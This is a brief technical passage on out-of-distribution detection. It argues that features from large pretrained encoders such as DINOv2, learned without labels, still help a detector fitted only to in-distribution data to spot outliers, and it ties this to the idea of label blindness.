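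Features from large pretrained encoders also provide information about outliers. DINOv2 learned without labels and still gives strong results, which is compatible with label blindness because a broad training task can depend on many of the same features as the labels. A detector fitted only to the features of ID data still benefits from what the encoder learned from other images.
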